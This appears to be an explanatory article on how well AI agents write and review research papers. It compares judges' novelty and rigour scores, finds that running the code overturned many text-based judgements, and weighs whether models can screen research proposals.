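If the count is sound, the novelty scores were very insensitive, because the judges' averages differed by only 0.4 points even though one group was more than four times as likely to introduce something new. Asking a model whether a paper introduces anything new, and what it is, may therefore be more useful than asking for a score out of ten. But the count could overstate the human papers' contribution, because researchers like to give small variations a new name and a new concept is not necessarily valuable.

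Model judges are known to favour model-written text, so the agents' lower novelty scores are more believable and their lead in rigour is less so. The judges also read only the text. In the study's last week, one laboratory started a journal in which agents served as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code and repeated experiments on the original data, and caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The organisers found that agents often overlooked errors in the experimental code when their reviews relied on the manuscript.

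Kiến Thức also reports that running the code to test important criticisms changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It doesn't make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', and it relies on another news site, so the figure is only a rough indication. Either way, judgements based on text were often wrong. The agents' score of 9.02 for rigour may therefore be due in large part to careful writing.

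Running the code did not narrow the gap in contribution. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Limited budgets may explain part of this, since small models are cheap to study, and the human researchers may have had more time and money per paper. The organisers expect better models to reduce the coding errors, but they think asking original questions still depends on people.

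### What models can screen and what they can't settle

The main argument for letting models screen for contribution is scale. People still had to sort through the studies from alphaXiv to find the results that deserved attention, and few teams can read 936 papers. ClaimNov's final verdict costs about one cent per proposal. Models can also predict some of what the field will value, since the best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested usually picked the more successful of two papers. That is accurate enough to decide the order in which a specialist reads papers.

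A model's ability to rank papers is weak grounds for letting it reject them by itself. Ranking one paper above another does not establish that either is worth publishing, and a model that has learned what past papers had in common may undervalue one that departs from them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, several checks rejected a large share of the ideas that researchers later found worth pursuing.

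Experts know more about what a field needs, but their judgement is not a fixed standard either. Human reviewers at NeurIPS rejected about half of the papers that other reviewers accepted, and experts preferred the model's ideas before anyone had tried them. Expert judgement seems most useful once there are results to assess. A project's later influence is better evidence, but it comes too late to help decide whether to accept the work, and citations partly reflect what is fashionable.

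A team could still test the gate by keeping every proposal its model rejects and checking a year later which ones other researchers published, much as Liu and colleagues did with their 400 ideas. Until it has those results, the team could let the model block a proposal only when it cites an earlier paper on the same idea, since a person can confirm that in minutes. Specialists would read the most promising of the remaining proposals, along with a few chosen at random from the bottom of the ranking.
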